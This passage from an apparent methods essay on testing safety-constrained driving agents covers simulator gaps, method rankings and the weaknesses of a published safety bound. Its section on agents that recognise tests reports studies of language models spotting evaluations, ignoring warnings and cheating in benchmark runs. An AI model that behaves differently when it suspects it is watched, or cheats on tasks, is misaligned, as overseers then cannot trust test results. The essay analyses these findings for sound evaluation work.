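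Deployment can also change how other drivers behave. If they learn that the car always yields, they may cut in more often, and traffic recorded before the launch would not include this change.

The held-out test is still necessary. As Kirk and colleagues point out, even an agent that will keep learning after deployment has to perform reasonably well from the start to be safe.

### Unseen by the agent, foreseen by the designer

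A context can be new to the agent even if the designers had already thought of it. This is always the case in a simulator, because someone had to write the setting that produces the context.

Holding out some of the traffic densities or levels of aggressiveness in Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ experiments would test the car in traffic it had not encountered in training. But it would not test the car in conditions the simulator lacks. If the simulated road is flat, every training and test merge will be on a flat road. The car also won't encounter cargo falling off a van unless the simulator includes it.

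Random seeds don't solve the problem, because the generator can produce only the kinds of objects and events written into its code, even in levels the designer has never seen.

Designers also tend to vary whatever is easy to vary, so a list of held-out contexts partly reflects what was convenient to simulate. Kirk and colleagues explain that rearranging objects or changing how a scene looks is generally easier than building a physics engine with adjustable settings. Of the 55 environments in their survey, they name only CausalWorld as making it easy to test changes in states, dynamics, observations and rewards together.

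What the simulator omits can dominate the risk. Suppose the car violates its limit in 0.1% of merges in all the conditions that the simulator can produce. In deployment, 1% of merges involve something it can't produce, and the car violates its limit in 20% of those. The overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 0.3\% ,$$

which is three times the test result. Two-thirds of the violations come from merges that no held-out split in that simulator could have included.

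Designers can get some evidence of how an agent will handle conditions they left out of training by holding out a whole setting instead of a few of its values. For example, a car could train only on level roads and meet its first slope in the final test. If it copes with the slope, and also with crosswinds and worn tyres, neither of which varied in training, there is some reason to expect it to cope with the next thing the designers left out. Each omitted setting counts as one observation, however many merges the tester runs with it. This method can only test settings that somebody thought to hold out.

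Two teams can also list hazards separately and compare the lists. Say one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$, of which the teams have found 25. More than five hazards are probably missing, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Accident reports are a useful third list, since they include events nobody predicted.

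### Better than another method, or safe enough

Most published tests compare methods, and a held-out split suits this purpose well. When two cars are tested on the same schedules, some of the simulator's faults affect both and partly cancel out in the comparison. For example, if simulated drivers are a little too polite, both cars will look safer than they are, but the safer one will probably still rank first.

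A claim that one car is safe enough has no such protection, and it also needs a threshold from outside the test, such as the collision rate of human drivers. In the forecasting study, the full safety layer cut the collision rate from 17.52% to 0.21%, a 99% reduction. If these figures are shares of episodes, about one episode in 480 still had a collision. At that rate, someone who drove through two such merges a day would crash about every eight months. A method can therefore be far better than its rivals and still be far from acceptable, although the simulated rate isn't a forecast for real roads.

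Even the ranking of two methods can depend on the mix of contexts. Suppose car A violates its limit in 1% of merges in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic, while car B's rates are 4% and 8%:

| Share of heavy traffic | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 6.0% |

Car A would score better in a test with mostly light traffic, even though car B would be the better choice for a city with mostly heavy traffic. A claim that one method is better should therefore come with the mix of contexts in the test, or the results for each context.

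Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may prefer an agent with a smaller generalisation gap for a new setting, even if another agent scored higher in the test, because the first agent's performance is less likely to change again. Applied to safety, this would favour a car with a violation rate of 4% in both seen and unseen conditions over one whose rate rises from 1% to 3%. The second car was safer in both conditions, so the argument depends on its rate rising further. If its rate rises to 5% at the next step away from training and the first car's stays at 4%, the first car will be the better choice. A tester can check whether this is happening by measuring both cars at two distances from the training range.

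### What a mathematical guarantee adds

A defender of these methods could reply that a proof can take over where testing stops. The forecasting study allows a fair test of this reply, because it includes a theorem about its safety layer. The theorem concerns clearance, the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. Over the next $n$ steps,

$$\Pr(\text{clearance falls below the margin } \varepsilon \text{ at any step}) \le \alpha + nq .$$

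Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the true context lies outside the forecast range, and $q$ is the chance at each step that the clearance is lower than the model's cautious prediction.

The layer accepts a sequence of actions only if the predicted clearance is at least $\varepsilon$ in the worst context within the range. Clearance can therefore fall below $\varepsilon$ only if the true context is outside the range or at least one of the $n$ predictions was too optimistic. The chance that any of these events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which gives the bound $\alpha + nq$.

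If $\alpha$ and $q$ are both 1% and $n = 10$, the bound is 11%. For longer periods, Tomashevskiy adds the bounds for successive blocks of $n$ steps, which counts $\alpha$ once per block. But the context stays fixed within an episode, so counting $\alpha$ once per episode is enough and gives a slightly tighter bound of $\alpha + Tq$ for $T$ steps. The last column shows the failure probability if the errors are independent and each happens as often as the assumptions allow.

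| Steps | Published bound | Context counted once | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 40 | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| 100 | 110% | 101% | 64% |

After ten blocks, the published bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out no failure rate. These are upper limits, and the car's actual failure rate may be much lower. But a regulator couldn't use a guarantee that allows failure in 41% of 40-step merges.

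Smaller values of $\alpha$ and $q$ would tighten the bound. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of failure over 40 steps, a designer could set $\alpha$ at 0.5% and $q$ at 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Confirming such a small $q$ would still take a large sample, about 24,000 independent predictions without an error, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound.

The method calibrates the size of its forecast range on its recent errors, choosing a range that would have contained the context in a share $1 - \alpha$ of recent episodes. This gives the promised coverage if the next episode resembles the recent ones, but after an unseen change the next episode may not resemble them. If the range contains the context in 99% of familiar episodes but only 70% once a new pattern begins, then $\alpha$ is really 30%, and the ten-step bound is 40% instead of 11%.

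The method updates the range from a sliding window of recent episodes. With 200 episodes in the window and $\alpha$ at 1%, the range depends on the second- or third-largest miss, so it grows only after two or three badly forecast episodes. The guarantee is therefore weakest during the first encounters with a new pattern, which are what an unseen test should measure. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the problem worse because it requires more past episodes, and a longer window holds more out-of-date traffic. Standard calibration of this type needs at least 99 past episodes for 1% and 199 for 0.5%.

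The theorem requires the range to contain the true context, but the calibration checks forecasts against the context that the method's own encoder estimates. If the encoder can't represent a slope, the forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still not account for slopes.

The clearance predictions also have to be reliable for the actions the layer selects, which is harder than being reliable on average. Suppose all 100 candidate sequences are unsafe, and the predictor wrongly passes each with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, at least one sequence passes 63% of the time, and the layer then chooses an unsafe sequence. Neighbouring sequences probably share many of their errors, so the real figure may be lower, but choosing among many candidates still favours the ones the predictor overrates.

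The published procedure doesn't quite match the theorem either. It checks step $k$ of a merge against the forecast for the $k$-th future episode, while the theorem uses the context of the current episode. The theorem also doesn't cover the fallback action.

Tomashevskiy makes a weaker claim for LILAC+, that the action satisfies the layer's limits if a safe action exists and the layer applies its rule correctly. This is true almost by definition. Whether those limits prevent collisions depends on accurate detection and forecasting of the context, and on changes staying within bounds.

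Conditional guarantees can't show on their own that an agent is safe in new contexts, because their conditions are themselves claims about those contexts. Kwon and colleagues similarly point out that the formal guarantees of shields using related calibration methods often don't hold when the underlying environment shifts.

A tester can still use the theorem as a list of things to measure. Under held-out changes, the tester can count how often the context falls outside the forecast range, how often clearance is lower than predicted, and how often the car uses its fallback. If the context falls outside the range 30% of the time instead of 1%, the guarantee no longer holds at its stated level, and the tester knows this before any car crashes. Without such measurements, a reader of the forecasting study can't tell whether the theorem's conditions held even in familiar traffic.

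### Agents that recognise a test

Every inference so far assumes that the agent would behave the same way if the test conditions arose in real use. Agents built on large language models, which developers often train further by reinforcement learning, can notice that they are in a test and act on it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly matched cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. They respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test, perhaps partly because they misjudged its purpose. Models that correctly guessed the purpose succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 23% for those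 that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave better. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told one of Anthropic's models that it was in a benchmark, and the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The OpenAI study is a counterexample to the claim by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, that test results are an "optimistic upper bound" on safety.

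A model's recognition that it is being tested works like a context setting that a held-out split can't vary, because every held-out context is part of a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 12% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70% of test cases and 10% of real ones, its violation rate is 5% in the test and 11% in use. Adding more held-out contexts would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Correcting for recognition is difficult, partly because a model's output doesn't always show that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. Comparisons between models may carry over to real use better than absolute rates do. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that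 did better in the warning test also tended to do better in real use. The company therefore combines fixed tests with observation of real use and a deliberate search for failures. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI paused its internal deployment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and built new tests from the failures it had observed.

### Sample wordings

The overstated versions below go beyond their evidence, though some of them may be true.

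| Evidence | Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| No violations in 59 contexts drawn at random from a list, with 20 merges in each | "With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the listed contexts would fail the same 20-merge check." | "The car is safe in unseen traffic." |
| Violation rates of 3% at densities of 30, 35, 40 and 45 | "The car's measured rate was within the 5% limit at all four densities." | "The car meets its limit at any density from 30 to 45." |
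| Car A had fewer violations than car B on the same 20 held-out schedules | "Car A was safer than car B on these schedules." | "Car A is safe when traffic changes." |
| The diabetes shield of Kwon and colleagues | "For seven algorithms, the shield raised average time in range for new simulated patients from 76.8% to 83.0%." | "The shield makes the agents safe for unseen patients." |
| The LILAC+ results table | "In one simulated merging test with strong changes, LILAC+ had 99% fewer violating steps than an agent without limits." | "LILAC+ keeps cars safe under unseen changes." |
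| The theorem in the forecasting study, with $\alpha$ and $q$ at 1% | "If the theorem's conditions hold, the chance of too little clearance in the next ten steps is at most 11%." | "The car is provably safe." |
| The warning test in the OpenAI study | "The models respected warnings in 46% of test attempts, and often mentioned that they were in a test." | "In real use, the models ignore more than half of all warnings." |

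For the merging car in the earlier model results table, a complete statement might read:

In simulation, the frozen agent broke its following-distance limit in 7% of time steps when traffic switched once, mid-merge, to conditions we had kept out of training and tuning. The rate was 2% under familiar switches. We chose the four unfamiliar types of switch by hand, and the rate was 18% in the worst of them. The agent exceeded its budget of one violating step per merge, so we do not consider it safe enough for these conditions. We have not tested repeated switches, sloping roads or real traffic.
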